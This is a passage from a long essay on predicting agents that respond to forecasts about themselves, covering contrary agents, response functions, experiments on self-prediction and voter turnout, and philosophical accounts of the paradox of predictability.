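| 2.0 seconds | 0.8 seconds | Too late by 0.3 seconds |
| 1.0 second | None | Noon passes while it is still choosing |

A forecaster who relies on these figures should check whether the agent expects a forecast and can decide in advance how to respond to each possible one. If deciding in advance cuts the agent's choosing time from 0.9 to 0.1 seconds, the total falls to 1.5 seconds, so a forecast that arrives 2.0 seconds before noon leaves half a second to spare. The two-light box is an extreme case, since its designer made the choice when wiring it.

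The agent might also be able to postpone the deadline. If it can put the payment on hold in 0.2 seconds, and does so as soon as it has read any forecast about the payment, it needs only half a second's notice. It can then take as long as it likes to choose. The forecaster should therefore check for ways to pause the payment, as well as ways to cancel it, before calling a forecast safe because it comes late.

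### Irreversible steps, permissions and budgets

The deadline for defeating a forecast may come well before the act it predicts. Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new server. At nine o'clock it deletes the only copies on the old server, and at ten it is due to switch the customers over. At half past nine it receives a forecast that the customers will be using the new server that evening. The agent has thirty minutes before the switch, which is a long time for a program, but it can no longer defeat the forecast by keeping the customers on the old server, because the records there are gone. It had to act before nine to do that.

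Agents sometimes reduce their own later choices on purpose. McCarthy gives the example of burning one's bridges, and suggests that people may do this because they fear their preferences will change. A forecaster who knows that an agent has removed an option can tell the agent that it won't take that option, because the agent can no longer make the forecast false.

A missing permission can rule out an alternative action. The records agent might decide to restore the old copies from a backup but be denied access. It may be able to ask an administrator for permission. If she usually answers within an hour, restoring the copies is an option when the forecast is about tomorrow, but not when it is about the next minute.

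An agent may have time to switch to another action but not enough money. If it had $20 to buy a set of data and has already spent $17, it can't switch to a rival set that costs $5, though it could have before it bought anything. Limits on computing can also rule out an action, and reconsidering a forecast uses some of the allowance. An agent with one database query left may use it to check the forecast and then be unable to make the query it needs to act on the result.

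People can lift these limits, sometimes because the agent asks them to. A forecast that relies on a limit should therefore state it, as in "It will buy nothing more today unless someone raises its budget".

### When the attempt sometimes works

In the payment example every delay was fixed, so the agent either had time to cancel or did not. Real delays vary. Suppose that cancelling the payment takes 0.75 seconds 30% of the time, when the bank's server is quiet, and 1.25 seconds the other 70%. The average is still 1.1 seconds. An agent that hears the forecast 2.0 seconds before noon has 0.8 seconds left after choosing, so it cancels in time in 30% of cases. The announced forecast "The payment will go out" is therefore right in 70% of cases, even though the agent always tries to make it false.

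In general, if a contrary agent's attempt to avoid the act succeeds with probability r, the announced forecast that it will do the act is right with probability 1 − r. If the agent tries only with probability q, and otherwise does the act, the forecast is right with probability 1 − qr. If the agent tried half the time, with the same 30% chance of success, the forecast would be right 85% of the time. These failures happen when the system is working normally, unlike accidents such as a burnt-out bulb in the two-light box.

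Participants in the pedal experiment also managed to stop only some of the time. In the third stage, when the red light came too late to keep them from starting to move, they pressed the pedal in about 58% of cases and stopped short in the other 42%.

Suppose the agent tries to cancel the payment every time a forecaster announces that it will go through, but with two seconds' notice, 70% of the cancellations finish too late. If she sees only that 70% of her forecasts came true, she might conclude that the agent usually goes along with them. She could learn from the log of cancellation requests that it resisted every one. If she gave it three seconds' notice, even a slow cancellation would finish in time, and her forecasts would fail every time.

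## Measuring whether the agent's choice depends on the forecast

An agent may hear a forecast about itself, have time to act differently, and still do what it would have done anyway. The response function f gives the agent's chance of acting after each possible forecast, so it shows whether the forecast makes a difference. The examples below assume that the agent succeeds at whatever it tries, so f reflects only its choices.

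### The shape of the response function

We can draw f as a graph whose horizontal axis is the forecast p and whose vertical axis is the agent's chance of acting. A runner who goes out on 80% of mornings whatever her coach forecasts has a flat line. If she tends to follow his forecasts, the line rises, and if she resists them, it falls. Bob's graph is a step that drops from 100% to zero when the forecast reaches 50%.

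| Response | f(p) | Told 20% | Told 50% | Told 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (ignores the forecast) | 0.8 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Rising (follows it) | 0.4 + 0.5p | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Falling (resists it) | 0.9 − 0.5p | 80% | 65% | 50% |
| Step (Bob) | 1 below 0.5, otherwise 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A steeper line means the runner reacts more strongly to the forecast. With the falling function, each 10-point increase in the forecast lowers the runner's chance of going out by 5 points.

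Testing a single forecast can't show how an agent's choice depends on the forecast. The runner goes out on 80% of mornings when she hears no forecast, and all three of her possible lines pass through 80% somewhere. A coach who only ever told her "80%" couldn't tell whether she was following his forecast or ignoring it. Testing two forecasts can also mislead. Bob reacts the same way to 60% and 90%, so an experimenter who tried only those would wrongly conclude that he ignores forecasts.

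Hearing a forecast can also change an agent's behaviour when the number in it has no effect. The runner might go out on 90% of mornings when her coach gives a forecast, whatever the number, because she then knows he is paying attention. Her line is flat because she neither follows nor defies the number, but a coach who relied on her record from mornings without a forecast would be off by 10 percentage points.

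### Why a choice might depend on a forecast

The agent may have money at stake, as in matching pennies, where two players each put down a coin showing heads or tails. The forecaster wins a dollar from the agent if the coins match and pays him a dollar if they differ, so her coin is a forecast of his. If he sees it first, he plays the opposite side every time.

He can also profit from knowing only a probability. If he learns that she will play heads with probability p, he expects to win 2p − 1 dollars by playing tails and 1 − 2p by playing heads, so tails is better when p is above one half and heads is better when it is below. This rule is the same as Bob's step, so Bob's behaviour, which looks stubborn, is also the best way to play this game for money.

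A forecast can also contain information about the options. A driver is choosing between a mountain pass and the motorway, and a friend who has read the road report tells him, "You'll take the pass." He infers that the pass is open and takes it. If she had said, "You'll take the motorway, like everyone else today," he might have expected a traffic jam and taken the pass instead. This information can lead an agent either to follow the forecast or to go against it.

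Or the agent may dislike being predictable, which is why the friend ordered lamb when the woman said he would have the fish.

A forecaster can often find out which reason applies by removing one. She can cancel the bet, or show the driver the road report before telling him her forecast. If he has read the report and her forecast still changes his route, he is responding to something other than information about the road.

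### An example in which defying pays

A woman is choosing between a week at the seaside, worth 10 to her, and a week in the mountains, worth 8. Her brother, who always claims to know what she will do, has written his forecast in a sealed note. Going where he didn't predict would be worth an extra 6 to her, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that he wrote "seaside".

- The seaside is worth 10 + (0.2 × 6) = 11.2.
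- The mountains are worth 8 + (0.8 × 6) = 12.8.

She should go to the mountains, although she would enjoy the seaside more if her brother had no opinion. If surprising him were worth only 2, the seaside would total 10.4 and the mountains 9.6, so she should go to the seaside. With the note sealed, the mountains are the better choice only if the surprise is worth more than about 3.3.

If he opens the note and it says "seaside", she no longer has to guess the forecast. The seaside is then worth 10 to her, and the mountains are worth 14, which is 8 plus 6 for the surprise. Any surprise worth more than 2 would change her mind. Revealing the forecast therefore makes a mildly contrary person more likely to defy it.

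The brother might announce a probability instead. Suppose her pleasure in surprising him is proportional to the probability he gave to the place she doesn't choose. If he gives the seaside probability p, the seaside is worth 10 + 6(1 − p) to her and the mountains are worth 8 + 6p. These values are equal when p is two-thirds. Her response function is a step, like Bob's, but it drops at 67% instead of 50% because she prefers the seaside to begin with. The more she enjoys surprising her brother, the closer the step moves to 50%.

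### Is it rational to respond to a forecast?

The decision theorist Jim Joyce might seem to rule this out. In a passage Askell quotes in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Joyce writes that it is always a fallacy to conclude that you should do something because you are likely, or unlikely, to do it. He was answering philosophers who worried that letting agents assign probabilities to their own acts might lead them to treat those probabilities as reasons.

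Such reasoning is bad because the fact that a man will probably smoke after dinner doesn't give him a reason to smoke. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) separates the question of whether you will lose from the question of whether to lose. You answer the second by weighing the reasons for and against losing, and you form an intention as a result. A long record of defeats is good evidence that you will lose again, but it isn't a reason to lose.

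Joyce's argument rests on the formula for expected utility. In his 2009 lecture slides, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, he writes the version for causal decision theory as

U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K).

Each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. P(K) is how likely she thinks K is, and u(A, K) is how much she values the result of doing A if K is true. We multiply the two for each K and add up the products. The probability that she will do A isn't in the formula, so it can't affect the answer. Joyce holds that act probabilities also drop out in evidential decision theory, the main rival.

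Askell replies that Bob may enjoy defying predictions. If he does, it doesn't seem fallacious for him to take other people's predictions into account. She points out that Joyce's remarks don't address this case.

The holiday example shows that Joyce's and Askell's positions are compatible when the forecast is someone else's. Joyce is right that the likelihood of an act isn't a reason to do it, and Askell is right that an agent can have a good reason to respond to a forecast. The hypotheses are "the note says seaside" and "the note says mountains", and the woman gives one of them a probability of 80%. We calculated the value of both holidays without asking how likely she was to choose either. The driver who infers that the pass is open isn't committing the fallacy Joyce describes either, because he is using the forecast as evidence about the road.

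Askell also considers an agent who likes to act contrary to her own predictions, which is harder to reconcile with Joyce's view. Suppose the woman wants to surprise herself instead of her brother, and is 90% sure she will go to the seaside. The seaside is worth 10 + 0.6 = 10.6 to her and the mountains 8 + 5.4 = 13.4, so she turns towards the mountains. But once she is 90% sure of the mountains, they are worth only 8.6 and the seaside is worth 15.4, so she turns back. Her probability for her own act now affects the result because it has become one of the things she cares about. Askell accepts that such a person will either mispredict herself or fail to act on her preferences, but doesn't think her reasoning is fallacious. (Philosophers also dispute whether she can hold such a probability while she is still deciding, as Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, explain.)

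A forecaster therefore can't assume that a rational agent will ignore her. She needs to find out what the agent values and whether the forecast affects how much of it the agent gets.

### People who predict their own behaviour

Most of the experiments on people have used forecasts that they made about themselves. In 1980 the psychologist S. J. Sherman published three experiments in which some people predicted whether they would agree to a request and later received the request. Others received the request without having made a prediction. Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999), in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, give the results:

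| Request | Agreed, without predicting | Predicted they would agree | Agreed, after predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an essay against their own opinion | 67% | 29% | 33% |
| Sing the US national anthem over the telephone | 68% | 44% | 42% |
| Spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity | 4% | 48% | 31% |

People had too high an opinion of themselves. Compared with what the other group did, they underestimated their willingness to write the essay by 38 points and overestimated their willingness to collect money by 44. But making the prediction changed what they did, so their predictions differed from their own behaviour by only 4 and 17 points. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing". The experiments were small, with 36, 52 and 91 participants.

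Later researchers found the same pattern elsewhere. In a study of 81 students with a take-home quiz, 29% of those who had made no prediction resisted the temptation to cheat. Of those asked to predict, 59% said they would resist, and 51% did. Lapsed health club members averaged 10.25 visits over the next six months if they had predicted whether they would use the club, and 5.1 if they hadn't. Spangenberg and Greenwald observe that the effect had appeared mainly for acts that people think they ought to do, and when people had too little experience to predict their own behaviour confidently.

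These experiments measure the effect of asking for a prediction. They can't show the slope of f, because the researchers didn't choose what anyone predicted. A student who predicted that she would collect money may have been more generous than one who predicted that she wouldn't, and so more likely to agree even if nobody had asked for a prediction. The participants also had a reason to keep their word, which they wouldn't have had if a stranger had made the forecast.

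### Voting, and replications that failed

Voting is a convenient test because public records show who voted. *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) describes telephone calls to students at Ohio State University on the evening before the 1984 presidential election. The callers checked that each student knew where and when to vote, then drew a slip to decide whether to ask if the student expected to vote. All 32 students who were asked said yes.

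Among students who had made a prediction, 86.7% voted, compared with 61.5% of the rest, excluding four students who claimed to have voted elsewhere. The 25-point difference is large for one extra question, but it came from only 56 people. Greenwald and colleagues acknowledge that it no longer met the usual standard for statistical significance after they applied a common correction for small samples. The callers also asked the students who said yes for their most important reason for voting, so the prediction may not have caused the difference. A similar experiment on registering to vote found a gap of about 10 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

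Gerber, Orlich and Smith, in *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, repeated the voting experiment in a New England town for the March 2000 presidential primary, separating the effect of predicting from the effect of giving a reason. Some voters predicted whether they would vote, some gave a reason for voting, some did both, and a control group answered two demographic questions. The sample was 1,160 registered voters, according to J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*. Turnout didn't differ significantly between the groups. An earlier experiment in Seattle had suggested that making a prediction affects people who vote fairly often but not always. The New England researchers found no effect on these voters either.

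*Do You Have a Voting Plan?* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2010) reports a much larger test, with 287,228 registered voters, before the 2008 Democratic presidential primary in Pennsylvania. One group received a call encouraging them to vote. A second group received the same call and was also asked whether they intended to vote. A third group was asked this too, and the caller then helped them make a plan by asking when they would vote, what they would do beforehand and where they would be coming from. Most of the sample received no call.

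| Group | Turnout | Share reached by telephone | Estimated effect on those reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No call | 42.9% | 0% | – |
| Encouragement | 42.8% | 26.3% | −0.2 points |
| Encouragement and prediction | 43.4% | 25.8% | 2.0 points |
| Encouragement, prediction and plan | 43.8% | 23.0% | 4.1 points |

The effect of the prediction call wasn't statistically significant. Its standard error was 1.5 points, so the true effect could plausibly lie between about −1 and 5 points, which is compatible with a small effect but not with one of 25 points. Making a plan had a clearer effect, all of it among people who were the only eligible voter in their household. People in larger households were more likely to have answers ready for the planning questions, and Nickerson and Rogers suggest that many of them had already made plans by talking to one another.

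Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests of the question-behaviour effect. They measured its size with d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. The average d was 0.24, but small studies with large effects were over-represented, which suggests that some studies with disappointing results were never published. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.15. By a standard conversion, a d of 0.15 would raise the share of people doing something from 50% to about 57%.

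The effect also varied with the design:

| Type of test | Average d |
|---|---|
| Asked for a prediction | 0.29 |
| Asked about intentions | 0.12 |
| Behaviour measured in a laboratory | 0.38 |
| Behaviour measured in the field | 0.17 |
| Students | 0.31 |
| Non-students | 0.12 |
| Risky or undesirable behaviour | −0.05 |

The effect faded as more time passed between the question and the behaviour. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of the leading explanations, such as the ideas that people act to avoid the discomfort of contradicting themselves or that answering the question brings their existing attitudes to mind. The search for studies ended in March 2013.

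A forecaster who asks people to predict their own behaviour should expect a small push towards whatever they think they ought to do, and sometimes none at all. In Sherman's charity study, agreement rose from 4% to 31%, which is far larger than the average effect Wood and colleagues found.

### Reactance

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the term "reactance" for the urge to resist pressure on one's freedom to choose. Reactance would make a response function fall, because a more confident forecast of your behaviour may feel more like an attempt to control it.

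The self-prediction studies contain only indirect evidence of reactance. In a university fundraising campaign, 46% of alumni pledged money whether or not they had first predicted what they would do. After seeing the results, the researchers suggested that the alumni saw the question as an attempt to manipulate them, because the caller was from the university asking for money. But reactance would have had to cancel the usual effect of self-prediction almost exactly to produce equal percentages, and it is simpler to suppose that the question had no effect. The alumni had received such appeals before and may already have known what they would do, as 93% of those who predicted that they wouldn't give didn't.

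Wood and colleagues considered whether questions about regret might provoke reactance. Tests that asked people how much they would regret not acting had an average effect of 0.08, compared with 0.26 for the other tests. However, the regret tests also tended to ask about intentions instead of predictions, and tests that asked about intentions generally had smaller effects.

A better test would have a neutral caller give the forecast in half the cases and a caller with a stake in the outcome give the same forecast in the other half. If people acted against the forecast only when it came from the caller with a stake, reactance would be a good explanation.

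### Election forecasts and turnout

A related worry is that voters will stay at home if forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning make the result look certain. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested this in *Projecting Confidence* with an online game that 1,171 people played for five rounds. Each player had $15 and joined one of two teams at random. Voting cost $1 and, according to the instructions, made the player's team more likely to win. A player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it lost.

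Before deciding whether to vote, the players saw their team's expected share of the vote and its chance of winning. They believed these figures came from a poll of the players, but the researchers had drawn them at random. This random variation, which the self-prediction studies lack, shows how behaviour changes as the figures change.

Players voted most often when the chance of winning was close to 50%. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when that chance was moved 20 points away from 50%, and by 6.9 percentage points when it was moved 40 points away. Westwood and colleagues found no detectable effect of the expected vote share.

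The players seem to have relied on a rough sense of whether their vote might count, and weren't simply maximising their winnings. Voting cost $1, and a deciding vote was worth $4 because it would turn a $2 loss into a $2 gain. Someone who cared only about money should therefore have voted only if the chance of casting the deciding vote was above 25%, which requires a very close contest. In a follow-up, the researchers told players that their group had anywhere from about 32 to about 512 members. A single vote matters much less in the larger groups, but group size made no difference to how players responded to the forecast.

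The resulting curve is a hump, but it isn't strictly a response function, because the players heard a forecast of their team's result while the researchers measured whether they voted. A forecast of victory may therefore lower turnout without becoming less accurate. It defeats itself only if it keeps enough of the leading side's supporters at home while the other side's supporters still vote. In the game, the effect was much the same for players on the leading and trailing sides.

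An experimental game also lacks the sense of duty, the queues and the campaigns of a real election. The best real-world evidence that Westwood and colleagues cite is that turnout in French overseas territories was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of mainland exit polls. But an exit poll leaves little doubt about who has won, so it probably lowers turnout more than a forecast published weeks earlier would.

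A separate survey of 4,151 people showed that readers can badly misunderstand a probability. Participants who were told that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning expected her to get 64.6% of the vote on average. Others, who were given the equivalent forecast of a 55% vote share, expected 56.5% on average. People respond to what they think a forecast means, so expressing the same forecast in two ways can produce different response functions.

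### How to estimate a response function

Comparing forecasts with what people did afterwards doesn't show whether the forecasts influenced them. Suppose a coach has 50 keen runners, who go out on 90% of mornings, and 50 reluctant ones, who go out on 10%, and he tells each runner the correct figure. Each group would then run exactly as often as he forecast, so the runners would seem to be following his forecasts even if they all ignored them.

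The coach can avoid this by choosing at random which forecast each runner hears. About half the keen runners and half the reluctant ones then hear "90%", and the rest hear "10%". If the forecast has no effect, the runners who heard "90%" and those who heard "10%" will both run on about 50% of mornings. Any difference between them larger than chance would produce must come from the forecast.

He should also keep a group that hears no forecast, and try numbers across the whole range. With 2,400 runners in six equal groups, he might get these invented results:

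| Forecast | Share who ran |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 30% | 77% |
| 50% | 74% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 90% | 55% |

With 400 runners in a group, differences of three or four points can easily arise by chance. The fall of 16 points between 50% and 70% is too large for that. The coach would have missed it if he had tried only 10% and 50%, and he would have mistaken it for a steady decline if he had fitted a straight line to the results for all five forecasts. He could now run another round with forecasts of 55%, 60% and 65% to find out where the drop occurs.

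Smaller effects take more people to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 25 percentage points, like the one in the 1984 voting experiment, a researcher needs about 60 people in each group. For a difference of 3.4 points, like the one in the election game, the researcher needs about 3,400 people in each group.

Some people in a group won't hear the forecast because they don't answer the telephone or open the message. Leaving them out can bias the comparison, since people who answer may differ from those who don't. Nickerson and Rogers compared everyone they had assigned to each group and then adjusted for the share they had reached. Turnout in the prediction group was 0.5 percentage points higher than among people who received no call, and the callers had reached 25.8% of that group. Dividing 0.5 by 0.258 gives an increase of about 2 percentage points among the people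 reached.

People who are shown random numbers as forecasts may notice that they are inaccurate and stop paying attention. One solution is to collect forecasts from several real methods that disagree, and choose at random which method's forecast each person sees. Every forecast is then genuine, although the forecasts will cover a narrower range than random numbers would. They should also come from the source that will make them in practice, because people may ignore a stranger's forecast but respond to one from a machine that is right 99% of the time.

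Even a well-run experiment on a group measures only the average response. If half the members do whatever is forecast as more likely and the other half, like Bob, do the opposite, the share who act will stay at 50% whatever the forecast, even though every member is responding to it. The average can also change more gradually than any individual's behaviour. If each person stops acting once the forecast passes a personal threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the share who act falls steadily from 100% to zero as the forecast rises, even though each person switches abruptly.

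To find out how one agent responds, the forecaster has to give that agent different forecasts on many occasions, in random order. People remember earlier forecasts, so a person's choice on Friday may be a response to the forecast they heard on Monday. If the agent is a program, the forecaster can avoid this problem by restarting it from the same saved state before each forecast.

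## Why no announced forecast fits an agent that always does the opposite

The two-light box meets all four conditions, and P = not-P has no solution, so a forecaster who has to enter "red" or "green" at 11:59 will be wrong about which light it flashes at noon. (A probability can do better against some agents, but the box accepts only a colour.) The forecaster's failure seems odd if the world is deterministic, because the past and the laws of nature then settle which light will come on, yet someone who knew them completely still couldn't enter the right answer.

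### Three assumptions that cannot all be true

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Askell traces the conflict to three assumptions:

1. **Prediction:** some process accurately predicts the outcome of every process.
2. **Rebellion:** some process, when it receives a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
3. **Co-implementation:** the two processes can run together, so that the rebel receives the predictor's output.

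At least one of these has to be false, and which one we give up depends on the case.

Alan Turing's halting problem is to write a program that can predict, for any program and any input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone had written such a checker. With a few extra lines, a programmer could turn it into a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. It runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever", so the checker is wrong about it. As Askell points out, we can't keep the checker and deny that this program exists, because anyone who had the checker could build the program from it.

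In the grandfather paradox, we give up Rebellion. A man travels back in time to kill his grandfather before his father's conception. Since the man exists, his grandfather must have survived, so the attempt must fail, perhaps because the gun jams. Ismael compares the contrary box to a rocket that the philosopher John Earman imagined, which fires a probe into the past unless a sensor has already detected the probe's return. If the rocket fires, the sensor will have stopped it from firing, and if it doesn't fire, nothing has stopped it. Such a rocket could exist only if some part of it always failed.

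A forecaster with real information from the future would be in the time traveller's position. If she had seen the red light come on at noon, something must have prevented the box from responding to her entry. Sayan and Çağatay (2019), in *Logical and Nomological Obstacles to Foreknowledge of the Future*, also argue that foreknowledge faces the same kind of problems as time travel. But an ordinary forecaster has only a calculation, which can be wrong, and anyone can check the box's wiring, so in the ordinary case we should give up Prediction.

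Denying Co-implementation would mean that the predictor and the rebel never work together, perhaps because the machine prints nonsense whenever the researchers show Bob its answer. Askell finds this unsatisfactory, since there is usually no independent reason to expect it. It is plainly false for the box, because anyone can type in a colour. She is inclined to accept that we can't always predict an agent, even with full information about it, but doesn't find this very worrying because the predictions that fail are ones that affect what they predict.

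### The observer outside and the forecaster inside

Rummens and Cuypers explain the failure by comparing the forecaster with an imaginary observer outside the universe. Let U₀ be the complete state of a deterministic universe at some early time. U₀ and the laws together determine both the forecaster's entry, P = g(U₀), and the box's action, A = h(U₀). The outside observer's forecast, P*, isn't an event in the universe, so it can't affect anything there.

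| | Outside observer | Forecaster inside |
|---|---|---|
| What the forecaster enters | P = g(U₀) | P = g(U₀) |
| What the box does | A = h(U₀) | A = h(U₀) |
| What a correct forecast requires | P* = A | P = A |
| Unknowns | P, A and P* | P and A |

The outside observer has three equations in three unknowns. The first two equations determine P and A, and the observer can then set P* equal to A, so there is always a solution. The forecaster inside has three equations but only two unknowns, P and A. U₀ already determines both, and the last equation requires them to be equal, so there is no solution if g gives green and h gives red.

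An extra equation doesn't always make a problem unsolvable. Astronomers are inside the universe, but they can predict where Jupiter will be because their calculations have no noticeable effect on its orbit. The contrary box is unusual because its wiring links A to P so that they never match.

Rummens and Cuypers add a default rule that settles what will happen. A forecaster who can't find a correct answer must enter "green". At 11:58 she can work out that she will enter "green" and the box will flash red. She knows that her forecast will be wrong, but she can't correct it by entering "red", because the box would then flash green.

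Scriven concluded that the information about a contrary agent must imply either a false forecast or none. Rummens and Cuypers reply that in this example it implies the right answer, which is red. Scriven mistook a limit on what the forecaster can do with the information for a gap in the information.

A forecaster can be in the outside observer's position without leaving the universe. If she writes "red" in her diary at 11:58, the note is correct, even though it is as much a physical event as the forecast she enters. Rummens and Cuypers emphasise that the forecast is a physical event, but it fails because the box responds to it, not merely because it is physical.

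An onlooker who sees her entry is in the same position. Scriven objects that a contrary agent might want to defeat the onlooker too, but he concedes that the number of forecasters it can defeat is at most one less than its number of options. With two lights, if one person forecasts red and another forecasts green, one of them has to be right.

### Is the forecaster missing information?

Other philosophers have looked for a reason why nobody could be a perfectly informed forecaster. We can test their explanations with a forecaster who only has to predict the box. She has its wiring diagram and knows that only the entry affects which light comes on. She can predict the box perfectly when someone else makes the entry, but she can't make a correct entry herself.

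Ismael argues that nobody inside a universe like ours could have enough information to deduce its future, even if its laws are deterministic. In Newton's physics, a distant body can exert a pull instantly, so however many facts a forecaster collects, the pull of another body might change what happens next. To deduce the future, she must also know that she has left nothing out, and she can't infer that from the facts she has collected.

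Special relativity leaves a similar gap in what the forecaster can know. Nothing travels faster than light, so only places and times from which light could have reached an event can affect it. Physicists call this region the event's past light cone, and a later event at the same place has a larger one. Light takes a little over eight minutes to reach the Earth from the Sun, so at 11:59 the forecaster can't know what has happened there in the past eight minutes. If the Sun flared at 11:51 and 20 seconds, the light would arrive about 20 seconds before noon, too late for her forecast but early enough to affect a box with a light sensor. However short the time between the forecast and the box's action, some light could still arrive in between.

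According to relativity, there is no objective fact about whether such distant events happen before or after the forecast. Ismael therefore treats information about the total state of the universe as information from the future, and doesn't regard a forecaster's lack of it as mere ignorance. A forecaster who had it would be in the time traveller's position.

This is a good reason to think that nobody inside the universe can predict everything. But it doesn't explain why the forecaster at the workbench fails, because a solar flare makes no difference to the box. The onlooker correctly predicts red with no more information about the Sun than the forecaster has. With no more information than that, a forecaster whose box flashes whatever colour she enters is always right.

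Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, objects that a forecaster might get tired of collecting facts and guess that her list is complete. If she happened to be right, she would have all the information she needed without knowing that she had it all, and the box would still make her forecast false. Dorst also imagines a universe like John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to the state of their neighbours. If this grid had labelled edges, someone inside it might be able to inspect every cell and learn the state of the whole universe.

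Later in the same article, Ismael also says that even a forecaster with complete information would fail, because the forecast is one of the causes of the outcome it is meant to predict. She calls this interference. In a commentary on her work, the physicist Carlo Rovelli describes it as the technical key to her account of why the future is open.

In her simplest example, someone asks a machine, "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?" Either answer is wrong, though either would be right if the question ended with "yes" instead. Learning more about the universe wouldn't help the machine answer the original question, so this explanation also applies in practice.

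### Laws as a summary of everything that happens

Dorst defends an explanation that Ismael proposed in a 2016 book and later abandoned. It relies on Humeanism, the view that the laws of nature don't make anything happen. In the best-known version, the laws are the simplest and most informative summary of everything that ever happens, including future events. Dorst compares the laws to a melody, which consists of notes and doesn't force the pianist to play any of them.

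Suppose a forecaster has a correct description of the universe at some past time and calculates correctly from what she thinks are the laws. If the box then proves her forecast false, she was wrong about the laws. A Humean can explain why she was bound to be wrong. The laws summarise events, including her forecast and the box's response, so by doing the opposite of what she forecasts, the box makes the laws different from the ones she used. Dorst compares this to having to name the melody someone is playing on a piano by striking a note on the same piano, which changes the melody.

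On the rival view, the laws already exist and govern what happens. Dorst compares them to a stone tablet on which God has written, in plain English, everything that will happen. If you read on the tablet which light the box will flash, and your prediction then goes into the box, you must have misread the tablet, however often you checked it. Dorst thinks people who hold this view can't explain why you must have misread it.

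His own explanation works only if future events don't exist yet, because otherwise the complete summary would already exist and someone could guess it. He acknowledges that this view of time seems to conflict with some of our best physics.

The explanation also doesn't fit the forecaster at the workbench, who hasn't made any mistake about the laws. She correctly believes that entering "green" will turn on the red light, so she expects to fail. Dorst could reply that her failure doesn't puzzle him, since he calls it "perfectly obvious" that nobody can correctly guess the box's output and enter it. He wants to know why nobody can have the right laws and the right past state, calculate correctly from them, and enter the result.

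In Dorst's example, a researcher, Avi, guesses the laws and the state of the universe at some past time. Her colleague Trey plans to build a contrary box, use her guess to calculate which light the box will flash, and enter the result into it. Dorst argues that Avi should lose confidence in her guess when she hears of the plan, because if Trey calculates correctly, her guess must be wrong.

But she could doubt Trey's calculation instead. He has to calculate events that include his own calculation and the colour he will enter. If Avi's guess is right and the box works, Trey will either get the wrong answer or fail to finish in time. Since the guess can be correct, we don't need a special theory of laws to rule it out.

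### Is the problem one of computation?

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to Turing's proof. As Takács explains his argument, an observer's forecasts can fail even if the observer is outside the universe. The observer has to use some method to derive a forecast from U₀. If a computer inside the universe could follow the same method, an agent could use it to work out the forecast and then do the opposite. Gijsbers concludes that the paradox requires neither a revealed forecast nor a forecaster inside the universe.

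Rummens and Cuypers had argued that nobody could defy an outside observer, because the observer's forecast, P*, leaves no trace in the universe. An agent could find out P* only by working out its own action, A, so defying P* would mean A = not-A. Gijsbers's agent avoids this by copying the observer's method. When the observer applies that method to this agent, the method must either give a wrong answer or never finish. Both arguments can be right, because an agent may be able to defy an observer who relies on a fixed method the agent can copy, but not one who is simply right about everything.

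Takács accepts Gijsbers's argument but reports that Rummens rejects it as an artificial mathematical construction with no bearing on human agents. The workbench example gives Rummens some support. Turing's problem is unsolvable because no single program can handle every case correctly, whereas the box has two possible inputs and anyone can read the results off the diagram. With the default rule, the forecaster can compute everything in her situation, including her own entry, and she still fails. Gijsbers's argument matters more to someone who wants one method that works for every agent, including agents that can run a copy of it.

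Ismael makes a similar objection to the physicist Seth Lloyd, who used the halting problem to explain why we think we are free. Lloyd argued that in general we have no easier way to find out what we will decide than to make the decision. Ismael replies that an easier method wouldn't remove the difficulty, because anyone who used it could then act against the result.

### Does the failure need an explanation?

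Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that we can resolve the paradox without denying that a perfect forecaster is possible. In their example, someone says both that he correctly predicts you will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow and that you will choose not to have them when you hear this. He has contradicted himself, so we don't need physics to explain why what he says can't be true. They add that the paradox doesn't depend on determinism, since it also arises for a being that receives information from the future instead of calculating.

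Dorst agrees that a logical impossibility may not need an explanation, but he thinks we should prefer to have one. He says mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem is true to one that shows only that it is. He also mentions the old question of what happens when an unstoppable force meets an immovable object. We can answer that they can't both exist, but we learn more by discovering that there is no greatest possible force.

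Garrett and Joaquin's answer applies to the forecaster at the workbench, because the contradiction is the same however much she knows. It is less useful for working out what she could do instead. She can write the right answer in her diary or let an onlooker make the forecast, but to see this she has to know how a forecast reaches the box and what it does there. Rummens and Cuypers's equations and Ismael's idea of interference together explain both.

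Syrakos (2023), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks that much of the mystery disappears if we describe the box in purely physical terms. Suppose it has a green button and a red button for entering forecasts. The green button just switches on the red light, and pressing it counts as forecasting green only because people have agreed to interpret it that way. If they swapped the buttons' meanings, the same wiring would make every forecast correct.

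### What this means for free will

Scriven described an experiment to prove that he had "free will" in one sense. Someone guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he turns it the other way. Each guess has a one in two chance of matching the forecast an all-knowing psychologist would have made. After ten guesses, the chance that none matched is 1 in 1,024, so he has almost certainly defied at least one such forecast. But the two-light box would do equally well in this experiment, and Scriven himself regarded the ability as fairly trivial.

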